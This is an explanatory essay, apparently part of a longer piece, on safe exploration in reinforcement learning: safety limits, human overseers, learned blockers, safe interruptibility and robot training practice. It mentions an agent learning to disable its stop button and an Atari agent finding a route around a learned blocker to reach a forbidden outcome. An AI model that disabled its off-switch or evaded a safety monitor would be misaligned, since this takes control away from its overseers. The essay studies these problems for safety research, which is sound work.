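# Making safety during learning the job of the learning algorithm

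## Learning by trial and error, and who prevents the harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the result. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, walking and flying robots, and language models. Nobody shows the system the correct actions in advance, so it has to find good ones by trial and error. Outside a simulation, some of the errors break equipment or hurt people. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing that harm while the system is still learning.

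Experimenters (the people who run the training and can watch, stop or reset it) usually prevent harm with simulators, hand-written rules and a person ready to press a stop button. Other research tries to make the learning algorithm itself stay within a safety limit from the first step. How far an algorithm can do that depends on what "safe" means and what information it receives.

### How a system learns from reward

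Suppose a small wheeled robot has to carry parts across a raised platform in a workshop. Three sides of the platform have rails, and the fourth is an open edge above a concrete floor. Painted lines divide the platform into squares, and at each step the robot moves one square left, right, forward or back.

The robot's *state* at each step is the square it stands on and whether it holds a part. An *action* is one of the four moves. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test problems from DeepMind, gives +50 for reaching a goal and −1 for every step. The same rewards would work for the platform, with perhaps −50 for a fall. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and it ends with a delivery, a fall or the hundredth step. The robot then goes back to the start, and after a fall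 someone has to carry it there. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

Many algorithms do this with a table of estimates. For every square and every move, the table holds a guess at the total reward still to come if the robot makes that move there. After each move, the algorithm adds the reward received to the highest estimate for the robot's new square, then shifts the old guess part of the way towards that sum. Because the guesses start arbitrary, the entry for stepping left off an edge square drops only after the robot has taken that step. A robot that learns only from reward must therefore go over the edge before it can learn to avoid it.

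A robot that always made the move with the highest estimate would settle on the first route that worked and never discover a better one. So the algorithm also needs *exploration*, which means taking some actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. The simplest rule, ε-greedy, makes a random move with a small probability ε and the highest-rated move otherwise. Another standard rule, Boltzmann exploration, favours higher-rated moves but gives every move some chance. Both rely on random actions, and Leike and colleagues point out that neither guarantees safety.

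Under the ε-greedy rule, the robot can be likely to fall even when its estimates are right. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the robot is working on squares beside the open edge, where its preferred move keeps it on the platform. It still makes a random move on 10% of its steps, and one random move in four is a fall, so the chance of falling is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 per step. The chance of lasting 100 such steps is 0.975 to the power of 100, or about 8%, so the robot has about a 92% chance of falling within those steps.

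More training would not help, because the robot has nothing left to learn about the edge. Cutting ε to 0.01 lowers the chance of a fall over 100 steps to about 22%, but over 1,000 steps the chance is back at 92%. Setting ε to zero would stop the random falls, but it would also stop the exploration. The robot could still fall early in training, when its estimates are arbitrary and the move it prefers may lead over the edge.

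The choice of algorithm affects how many steps the robot spends in danger. Q-learning rates each move as though the best possible moves would follow it. It ignores the robot's random moves, so it learns to prefer the shortest route even where that route runs right along the edge. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, rates each move by what the robot actually does next, including random moves, and tends to learn a longer route farther from the edge. This policy is safer, but the robot still has to fall in order to learn it if reward is its only source of information.

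### Safe at the end and safe on the way

Once training is over, the experimenter can switch exploration off. A robot running the finished policy may then carry parts for years without falling, even if it fell 200 times during training. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014), a paper on robots that work beside people, already separated the safety of the learning process from the safety of the learning result. It did so because a person who stands next to a robot while teaching it needs protection during the teaching as well as afterwards.

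Leike and colleagues make the same separation when they define safe exploration as the problem of building a system that keeps within its safety limits "not only during normal operation, but also during the initial learning period". Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, state the requirement in terms of policies. Training produces a long series of policies, each a revision of the one before, and every one has to be safe, including the first.

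The *Gridworlds* experiments show how far ordinary algorithms are from meeting that definition. In one test problem, a robot that is not waterproof has to reach a goal on an island, laid out on a grid of at most ten squares by ten. If the robot enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step the environment also gives the robot its distance from the nearest water, which it is supposed to keep above zero even while learning. The researchers trained two well-regarded algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Rainbow began with every move random and reduced the share of random moves to 1% over 900,000 steps. Both algorithms learned to solve the problem, but each entered the water more than 100 times first. Neither had any mechanism for using the distance reading, so it made no difference.

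A2C and Rainbow passed when judged by their finished policies. Catching their failure requires a measurement that covers the whole of training, so OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated navigation tasks, compares algorithms partly by their average cost over the training run. *Cost* is a number, separate from the reward, that records harm or danger, such as a robot running into clutter.

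The gap begins in the theory behind the algorithms. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) says that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful, and that most algorithms that learn as they go try nearly every behaviour. Theorists who let actions have lasting effects on the environment typically assume that every action can be undone. That assumption is harmless in a simulator, but a real platform can break if it drops onto concrete.

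### Three strengths of safety limit

A *safety limit* is a stated bound on cost that the system must not exceed, or a stated set of states it must not enter. A *violation* is an occasion when the system breaks the limit. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of work from both control engineering and machine learning, sorts these limits into three levels.

The weakest bounds an average. Write C for the total cost of an episode and d for the bound. The limit is then

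E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the ways the episode could go. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step on a square beside the edge, and d is 5. A robot that spends five steps there in every episode meets the limit. So does a robot that stays clear in 95 episodes out of 100 and spends all 100 steps of the other five on the brink. Brunke and colleagues place average limits on the same level as simple penalties, which encourage safe behaviour and guarantee nothing about any one step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, adds that under soft limits of this kind the system remains free to explore every action and state, dangerous ones included. The attraction is that nobody has to supply a model of the robot or the platform, because the system picks up the safety aspects from experience.

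A stronger limit bounds the probability of a violation:

P(at least one violation) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number such as 0.01. The formula is incomplete until somebody states the period it covers. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each time step separately, whereas Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a whole episode, and the difference is large. If the robot is safe with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. A limit per episode leaks in the same way over a training run: with δ at 0.01 and 10,000 episodes of training, the limit tolerates around 100 falls. For the ε-greedy robot on its 100 edge steps, holding the chance of a fall to 5% would mean an ε of about 0.002, one random move in 500 steps.

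Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable choice of cost makes an average limit imply a probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent. If every violation has a cost of at least 1, the probability of having any violation cannot exceed the average total cost, so keeping that average at or below δ also keeps the probability at or below δ. A probability limit does not imply the same average limit. Suppose the robot clips a storage rack in one episode out of 100, but clips it 50 times in that episode. If each clip has a cost of 1, the robot meets a probability limit of 0.01 while its average cost is 0.5.

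The strongest limit allows no violation ever. Yang and colleagues write it as

h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2, … without end,

where xₜ is the state at step t and h is a function that is positive in the forbidden states and zero or negative everywhere else. For the robot, h would be positive when it is over the edge. They work with deterministic environments, in which the same move from the same state always has the same result. Where chance plays a part, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) cautions, the probability of a violation can rarely be brought down to zero. If a wheel occasionally slips by a square, a robot beside the edge can fall whichever move it picks, and the only way to keep the strongest limit is to stay off every square from which a slip reaches the edge. If slips have no maximum length, no such squares exist.

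A hard limit is therefore not always better than a soft one. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision in self-driving or a breach of voltage limits in a power system, but warns that they require accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour. It accepts soft limits when the system is exploring in simulation, when the limit expresses a preference, or when the system can recover from a violation. By that standard, the platform's open edge calls for a hard limit, while a soft one is enough for a scuffed crate.

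Any of the three limits, however strict, can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy used during learning. Mestres and colleagues observe that the popular methods for training under an average-cost limit generally do not guarantee that the limit holds throughout learning. For people in the workshop while the system is learning, a modest limit that holds from the first step may be worth more than an absolute one that applies only to the finished policy.

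### What it means for the algorithm to be responsible

Here, the part of a set-up that is "responsible" for safety is the part that the safety guarantee belongs to. This does not imply blame or legal liability. A court might hold the workshop's owner liable for a broken foot regardless of which part the guarantee belonged to.

One way to find which part is responsible for safety is to change the parts and see whether the guarantee survives. If a rail along the open edge keeps the robot from falling whichever learning algorithm is running, the platform provides the guarantee. If a person at a stop button replaces the rail, the guarantee depends on her attention and lapses when she is distracted. If the robot still keeps to the limit without the rail or the person, because the algorithm never selects a move without grounds for treating it as safe, the algorithm provides the guarantee.

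Even then, safety guarantees are conditional because, as Brunke and colleagues put it, they can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. For example, an algorithm may provably keep the robot on the platform provided that its wheels never slip by more than one square. If oil on the floor makes them slip further, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a safety claim should therefore define its hazards, specify which person or component has the authority to intervene, and rest on evidence that covers learning as well as operating conditions.

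Four parties can help prevent harm during training, and they differ in what they know and what they can do once it has started.

The *user* wants parts moved from one side of the platform to the other. She knows which harms matter, for example that a dropped part is a nuisance but a robot landing on somebody is a disaster. Unless she is also running the training, she cannot act on that knowledge during it, so somebody has to get it from her beforehand and write it down. The *experimenter* runs the training and can see things the robot's sensors miss, such as a colleague walking underneath the platform. He can halt the robot, put it back on its starting square or fit a rail, but he usually cannot judge each move before the robot makes it.

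The *designer* writes the learning algorithm, often years earlier and with no particular platform in mind. She decides how the algorithm chooses its exploratory moves and whether it can use a cost or a limit, but she is usually absent when the robot runs. The *algorithm* selects every move, so it has more opportunities to prevent a fall than any of the people do. But it can use only what the designer built into it and the numbers it receives: the state, the reward, and a cost or a limit if somebody has supplied one.

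One person can fill several of these roles, and it is easy to miss a task that none of them covers. In the island environment of *Gridworlds*, the experimenters supplied the distance to the water, but the designers of A2C and Rainbow had given those algorithms no way to use it. No part of the set-up guaranteed safety, which mattered little only because the water was simulated.

Yang and colleagues divide responsibility for safety differently. They assume that nobody can interrupt a run before the task is finished, so the algorithm cannot rely on being stopped just before it becomes unsafe and must choose actions that let it stay safe indefinitely. They also give the algorithm some prior knowledge of how the environment behaves, because they consider safe exploration almost impossible without it, and they assume that a run can begin from any state. Someone still has to supply that knowledge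 and, on a real platform, put the robot in its starting state.

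## How experimenters keep training safe

Most of the measures that keep a learning robot from doing harm are outside its learning algorithm. The experimenter can move the training into a simulator, write a rule that overrides bad moves, fence the robot in, put it back after each failure, or stand ready to take over. These measures work even with an algorithm that cannot use a cost or a limit, like the two that kept entering the water in *Gridworlds*. But each usually requires the experimenter to know the danger in advance or spend many hours watching the robot.

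### Moving the training into a simulator

A fall in a simulator uses only a moment of computing time. The workshop robot can fall off a simulated platform thousands of times, learn where the edge is, and start work on the real platform with a policy that avoids the edge. This works only if the simulator matches reality, especially near hazards. If the simulated wheels grip better than the real ones, the robot may learn that a route along the edge is safe and then slip off the platform on its first real delivery.

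Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), researchers who improve these models by reinforcement learning have worked mostly in simulation, because the method needs many trials and exploring with a real robot can be unsafe. The review also notes that it is hard to match the physical parameters of real objects in a simulator and to reconstruct the layout of a scene, which often requires views from several cameras.

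Some teams train a simulator on data instead of building one by hand. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot's policy inside a video model that predicts the camera frames following a proposed movement. One component estimates from these frames whether the task succeeded, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. Collisions in training happen only in predicted video. Errors in the video model matter as much as errors in a hand-built simulator, because the policy can come to depend on either.

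Simulation is hardest when a task involves people. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that accurately simulating humans is infeasible for many tasks, partly because people change their strategy in response to the machine. It also argues that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) argues that simulation helps in training self-driving cars, but that much of the training has to take place in a physical car.

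### Overrides, fences and resets

An override is a hand-written rule that takes control from the policy in situations the experimenter listed in advance. On the platform, the rule might move the robot back two squares whenever it stands beside the open edge. Turchetta and colleagues give conditions under which such a rule prevents every violation during learning. The list must include every unsafe state and every state from which a single action could lead to an unsafe one. For a robot that moves one square at a time, listing the row along the edge is enough. If a wheel can slip and carry the robot one extra square, the list needs two rows. The rule must also bring the robot back without an accident.

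The person writing the rule does not need to know how to carry parts, only roughly how the robot moves near the danger. Turchetta and colleagues cite stall prevention and collision avoidance in aircraft as systems that come close to absolute safety. An override protects only against the hazards on its list, so it protects less well as the possible accidents become more varied.

Fences and force limits restrict where the robot can go and how hard it can push, whatever the policy proposes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to push a plug into a socket. The gripper could move only 3 cm to either side of its starting point, 16 cm down and 1 cm up, and could turn by only about half a degree. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement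 Learning*, limited force as well. In their system, HIL-SERL, the policy proposes a target position, and a lower-level controller pulls the arm towards it as a spring would. The controller caps the distance between the arm and the target, which limits how hard it pulls. Luo and colleagues wanted this controller to make it safe for the learning algorithm to try random actions.

Limits on a robot's motion have to leave room for the task, so they can't prevent every accident. The socket lies inside the permitted range, for example, and the robot can still jam the plug against it. Some tasks also rule out the gentlest controller. When Luo and colleagues taught an arm to whip a block out of a Jenga tower and to flip an object in a pan, they bypassed the spring-like controller and commanded forces directly to accelerate the arm. A physical fence is also needed to keep people out because, as *Vision-Language-Action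 Models for Robotics* notes, current systems often cannot detect a person who enters the workspace unexpectedly.

In a *hard reset*, a person or equipment outside the algorithm restores the scene after the system reaches a state it cannot leave by itself. Robot laboratories also reset the scene routinely between attempts. For each HIL-SERL task, either a scripted motion or the operator did this. Luo and colleagues made resetting easier in one task by counting a computer memory card as inserted when it was fully in its slot but the lock had not closed, so that it would come out again for the next attempt.

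Resets happen after a safety limit has been violated, so they do not enforce it. They make violations tolerable, provided that the damage can be repaired. An experimenter can repeatedly lift an undamaged robot back onto the platform, but she cannot undo an injury to a colleague that way.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A person can recognise dangers that nobody listed beforehand. Saunders and colleagues tested how far this ability goes in three Atari games. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer found unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so they chose outcomes to stand in for one. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, which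 happens mainly by touching the Coyote.

Two of the researchers served as overseers. At each step, the overseer saw the screen and the action the algorithm proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the algorithm received a penalty. This went on for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that a person could keep up. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker replaced the human overseers for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

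Without oversight, the algorithms caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which still amounts to about 100 deaths in a million frames.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. Dying at the right moment on the first level lets the player repeat part of it and collect more points than on the harder second level. The Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the algorithm found another. It moved the bird along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training images, and the death rate climbed almost to the level without oversight. The researchers looked through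 the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. So even two attentive researchers had made mistakes in a few hours of watching a simple game, and the learning algorithm had millions of frames in which to find situations the Blocker handled wrongly.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them. The catastrophes became rare but never stopped. In Pong, this was because the neural network lost some of what it had learned about the danger as it kept learning from new experience. Even after mastering the game, the algorithm proposed a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes. It stopped only when the researchers both froze the network and removed the randomness from its choices. With this kind of algorithm, an experimenter who withdraws the protection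 once the system seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes would see accidents again.

The experiment also allowed an estimate of the labour involved:

labour = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the algorithm attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, so collecting them took roughly 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours. Attempts were that frequent only because the algorithm had just begun to learn. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of uninterrupted watching, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers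 estimated that an algorithm might need 100 million frames to see all the ledges, and that overseeing it would take a person at least a year.

Algorithms that learn from less data would shorten the time a person has to watch, though perhaps by less than hoped. Saunders and colleagues point out that an algorithm that quickly stops making mistakes also stops producing the examples the Blocker needs. They suggest having the system look for catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, or calling the person only when danger is near. The second option requires a method for deciding when to call that never misses a new danger.

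Their tests also made the overseer's job easier in two ways. The researchers could slow the games down, which isn't possible with a falling robot, and they chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can avert. In ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames earlier, so intervening at the last moment may be too late.

### How interruptions change what a system learns

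Stopping a learning system also changes the experience it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, which its owner prefers, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is then worth an average of 0.5 per job, and the robot learns to stay in and sort. The person wanted only to keep the robot dry but has unintentionally changed its task. A robot that loses reward whenever someone presses its stop button may also learn to disable the button if it can.

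Orseau and Armstrong call a system *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, during which the system follows a fixed rule such as "back away from the edge". Whether the interruption has a lasting effect on what the system learns depends on how the algorithm updates its estimates.

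Q-learning, as in the workshop example, updates its estimates as if the robot will make the best available move next, while Sarsa uses the move the robot actually makes. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, Q-learning shifts its old estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and Sarsa towards r + γ Q(s′, a′). Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of making move a′ in state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the robot steps onto a square beside the edge, and the experimenter presses a button that makes it back away. Q-learning still uses the value of the best move available from that square, but Sarsa uses the value of backing away, so its estimate for stepping onto the square drops.

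Orseau and Armstrong use this difference to prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses a move drawn from its own policy instead of the move that the interruption imposed. Leike and colleagues note that policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and include A2C, are not safely interruptible either, though a modification sometimes helps.

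The proof for Q-learning has two conditions that matter for physical safety. The first is that every state must be reachable from every other, so the proof doesn't cover permanent damage. The second is that the button must sometimes fail, because if it stopped the robot every time in some situation, the algorithm might never explore that situation enough to learn the best behaviour there. The probability that an interruption takes effect therefore starts below 1 and rises towards it during training. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that a press has no effect after t steps can be as high as 1/log t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. An experimenter might accept that risk if she presses the button to save time, but not if somebody is standing under the edge.

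Some experimenters, however, want the algorithm to learn from interruptions. Saunders and colleagues added a penalty to each blocked action for this reason. On the platform, a Q-learning robot may go on preferring the route along the edge, so that someone has to keep pressing the button, while a Sarsa robot learns to stay away. Even when a person protects the robot, then, the update rule the designer chose can determine whether the robot learns to avoid the danger.

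### Protections that end with training

Whether a system should learn from its rescues depends partly on whether it will still be rescued after training. Turchetta and colleagues study protections that exist only during training, like the training wheels on a child's bicycle. Their example is a laboratory's motion-capture equipment, which can prevent collisions but is unavailable once the robot leaves the lab. They reason that a safety controller practical enough to use after training will probably be part of the system from the start. By that test, a force limit in the arm's own controller would stay with the robot, as would a Blocker that runs on its computer, but the simulator, the rail and the operator would not.

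For protections that stay behind, Turchetta and colleagues limit how often the system may rely on them. Let κ be the average number of falls per episode that the experimenter will tolerate once the protection is gone. During training, let the average number of falls be at most κᵢ and the average number of rescues at most τᵢ. If

τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ,

then any policy that keeps to both training limits will also keep to the final one. The reasoning is that without the protection, each rescue could become a fall, and the falls that it failed to prevent would still happen. Suppose the experimenter fits a rail that stops every fall, and κ is 0.01. The robot may then touch the rail at most once in 100 episodes on average. A robot that leans on it once in 20 episodes has a perfect safety record and is not ready to work without it.

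In a method by Turchetta and colleagues, an automatic teacher chooses which protection to use at each stage of training and improves its choices over a series of learners. They report that training was three orders of magnitude safer than with existing approaches, even when the protections could fail. The teacher does not need information about the task, but somebody has to supply the protections.

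### Who prevents damage in robot training today

HIL-SERL is a standard point of comparison for recent work on training real robot arms. An operator with a 3D mouse watches the arm and takes over when it is stuck or heading for a state it cannot recover from. The system stores and learns from these corrections. Luo and colleagues report that at first the operator intervened often and at length, then more briefly, and by the end not at all. The robots reached a 100% success rate on nearly all the tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The computer still started up after the robots had practised assembling its parts, so the practice had not ruined them.

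The operator's live corrections taught the robot as well as keeping training safe. With recorded demonstrations but no live corrections, success at inserting the memory card fell to 48%, and success at assembling a car dashboard fell to zero. For the Jenga task, Luo and colleagues judged live corrections impractical and relied on 30 recorded demonstrations. The whip in that task moves very fast, and Saunders and colleagues expected human intervention to fail in such conditions.

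Takeovers can distort learning in the opposite direction from the warehouse example. Suppose the robot moves the plug into a bad position, and the operator steers it back and completes the insertion. *ReF-HIL* (2026) points out that the success can then raise the estimated value of the earlier mistake. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable. Like Q-learning, HIL-SERL can learn from actions that its own policy did not choose, but the proof of safe interruptibility covers only the long run, and two hours of training is too short for it to apply. Real interventions are also often late, inconsistent or noisy, according to *GAINS* (2026).

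Liu and colleagues found four situations in which HIL-SERL needs its operator. The arm may hover around one spot, drift away from its target because of wrong value estimates, approach an obstacle, or get stuck near the object. Only approaching an obstacle is clearly a safety problem, so counts of human interventions combine those that prevent damage with those that save time.

Their own system, AutoSERL, replaces the operator with rules drawn from a single demonstration, recorded at a safe distance from obstacles. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the demonstrated path, a motion planner can bring it back to within half a centimetre. If the gripper makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of its six tasks, and on five of them it needed no more training time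 than HIL-SERL.

The rules sometimes hurt learning. Without the recovery step, the arm learned worse than with no guidance, because the path correction could steer it into positions close to failure. In a drawer-opening task, performance declined after about 19,500 steps when the guidance never ended. Liu and colleagues therefore switch off all guidance once the arm completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, except when they vary its starting position.

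Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) later measured the human share of the work under four training methods in *UniIntervene++*. They trained one robot arm on five tasks, from plugging in a USB connector to folding a towel, using HIL-SERL, AutoSERL, UniIntervene and their own UniIntervene++. UniIntervene fixes its recovery behaviour before training begins, while UniIntervene++ learns during training when to hand control to the policy, to a path correction or to a program of scripted movements.

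| Method | Training steps under human control, average | Range over the five tasks | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 39.15–76.57% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 9.90–32.30% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 0.10–33.55% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 0.00–2.58% | 89.67% |

AutoSERL did worse here than in its developers' own tests. In one attempt, the gripper closed without catching the ring it was meant to move. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, and the arm reached the target without the ring. A single successful demonstration contains no example of a missed grasp.

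In UniIntervene++, too, something other than the policy controlled the arm for much of the training, on average 56% of the steps, and almost all of that control was automatic. People intervened mostly for safety. Lin and colleagues report that they took over mainly early in training, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. In the longest run, about 82,000 steps over 131 minutes, a person controlled the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. The operator had to be ready for far longer than that, because nobody could know in advance when she would need to take over.

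## The case for making safety the algorithm's job, and the objections

An operator who waits two hours to act for 24 seconds is affordable when a laboratory is training one robot arm. The case for making the learning algorithm responsible for safety starts from situations where nobody can wait like that, or where waiting would not help. It has four premises:

1. People cannot list in advance every situation in which a learning system could do harm.
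2. People cannot watch every action, or react fast enough to stop the dangerous ones.
3. The people who apply learning algorithms are often not experts in machine learning.
4. More systems will learn in the real world, and some will go on learning after release, with no experimenter beside them.

The argument is that if all four premises are true, the algorithm itself should stay within the safety limit while it learns. Most of the premises come from three papers, and some premises have much better evidence than others.

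### What people cannot foresee or watch

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, accept that a hard-coded rule is often enough. Their example is a helicopter that learns to fly by trial and error, with a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such a rule works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could write enough rules for a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, which could fail in very many ways. Even for the helicopter, they expect a more general method to reduce the engineering each new machine needs.

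The Road Runner experiment supports them, since Saunders and colleagues had named the outcome to avoid but missed one of the routes to it. The distinction matters because somebody has to tell the algorithm what to avoid. "Never leave the platform" is easy to specify, but a list of every combination of speed, load and wheel slip that ends in a fall would have no obvious end. The premise therefore favours the algorithm when people can name the harm but not every way it could happen. If they cannot name the harm either, they cannot write a safety limit, and the algorithm has no advantage over them.

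Amodei and colleagues warn that a person asked to approve each risky action may face too many exploratory actions to review, or actions that happen too fast to judge. The labour estimates for the Atari games illustrate the first problem and the Jenga whip the second. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023) calls the human labour prohibitive for complex real-world applications. Liu and colleagues add that operators get tired, respond at uneven speeds and cost money for every hour of training. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions in robot manipulation and found them suboptimal and sometimes at odds with what the robot was learning. This matters more for teaching than for safety, because a clumsy correction can still prevent a collision.

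Nobody has to watch every action if the system can pick out the risky ones and wait for approval. Amodei and colleagues point out that it must then pick them out reliably and have something safe to do while it waits. The workshop robot can stand still, but a helicopter in a dive cannot. Both abilities would have to come from the algorithm or software attached to it, so a person can oversee a large learning system only if software already does part of the safety work.

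### Users who are not experts

The premise about expertise comes from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). They use "user" to mean anyone who applies a learning algorithm to a task, including the experimenter. The user might be a child with a Lego robot kit, an office worker fitting a line to data in Excel or a researcher building part of a self-driving car. Many users are experts in their own field, such as medicine, but not in machine learning or statistics.

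An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), shows how hard the user's task can be even with one of the simplest tools in statistics. An employer wants to predict job applicants' aptitude from a single score for résumé quality. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size. Average aptitude is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, and each résumé score is the applicant's true aptitude plus random noise. The straight line that minimizes the average squared error predicts an aptitude of two-thirds of the résumé score. On average, it therefore predicts 0.67 for the first group and −0.67 for the second, underrating the first by a third of a point and overrating the second by the same amount.

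This gap comes from the goal of minimizing squared error, which pulls every prediction towards the overall average because part of any extreme résumé score is noise. A user who noticed the gap would probably look for the cause elsewhere. But neither group is a minority in the data, the records contain no bias, and the algorithm never sees which group an applicant belongs to. No curve would predict better than the straight line, and more data would not close the gap.

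The user could subtract a penalty of λ times the size of the gap from the algorithm's score, but would then have to choose λ. In the résumé example, halving the right value leaves the gap well above the user's limit, and doubling it makes the predictions needlessly inaccurate. To find the right value, Thomas and colleagues needed extra analysis and more data than a real user would have. They reason that someone whose algorithm tunes a neural network to control a robot is even less likely to know which network settings would cause the robot to injure a person.

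The premise is weaker for robotics laboratories, where the people running the training are usually experts. It matters most where a clinic or a small factory uses an algorithm that someone else wrote.

### How far training has moved into the real world

By 2019, most successes of reinforcement learning had depended on simulators. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) predicted a shift towards training directly in the real world. They expected this especially for very complex systems and for tasks where AI systems interact with people, because useful simulators for these would be hard to build.

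By 2026 the forecast has partly come true for robots. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Robots attempted the tasks while people marked the attempts as successes or failures and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The company then retrained the model on the results, which roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated one shared model while 16 two-armed robots worked on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and reached an average success rate of 95%. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots learned to package phones by pooling their attempts, and their success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

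All of these robots started from models trained on human data, not from random movements. Physical Intelligence, for example, first trained its model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Practice on real hardware then refined behaviour that was already fairly competent, which avoids much of the danger of an untrained policy. Wang and colleagues train on working robots because fixed datasets miss rare failures and the variety of real homes and shops, whereas the forecast by Ray and colleagues stressed a different motive, the difficulty of simulating people.

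For robots that handle objects, the claim that a learning system will have no experimenter beside it is still mostly a prediction. Amin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use human interventions. The 96 robots needed no live corrections in the final stage of training, but they had received them in an earlier stage. Operators also continued to label the outcome of each attempt and reset the scene, and a larger fleet needs more of that work.

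Real-world training has spread faster than safety limits in the algorithms used for it. Both fleets learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones, but their learning objectives reward only success at the task. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 when an attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* maximizes the probability of success. Neither has a separate penalty for harm. If a robot knocks over a cup but finishes its task, the attempt counts as a success unless the person labelling it treats the knocked-over cup as a failure.

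### Constraining the algorithm instead of the solution

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that people cannot do the whole job, not that an algorithm can. Amodei and colleagues are hopeful because it often takes very little knowledge to tell a dangerous experiment from a safe one. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. But mathematical proofs confirm that an algorithm needs some knowledge of this kind, and it has to get it from somewhere.

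Thomas and colleagues give the idea of making an algorithm responsible a precise form. Machine learning usually starts from a problem of the form

find the θ in Θ that maximizes f(θ).

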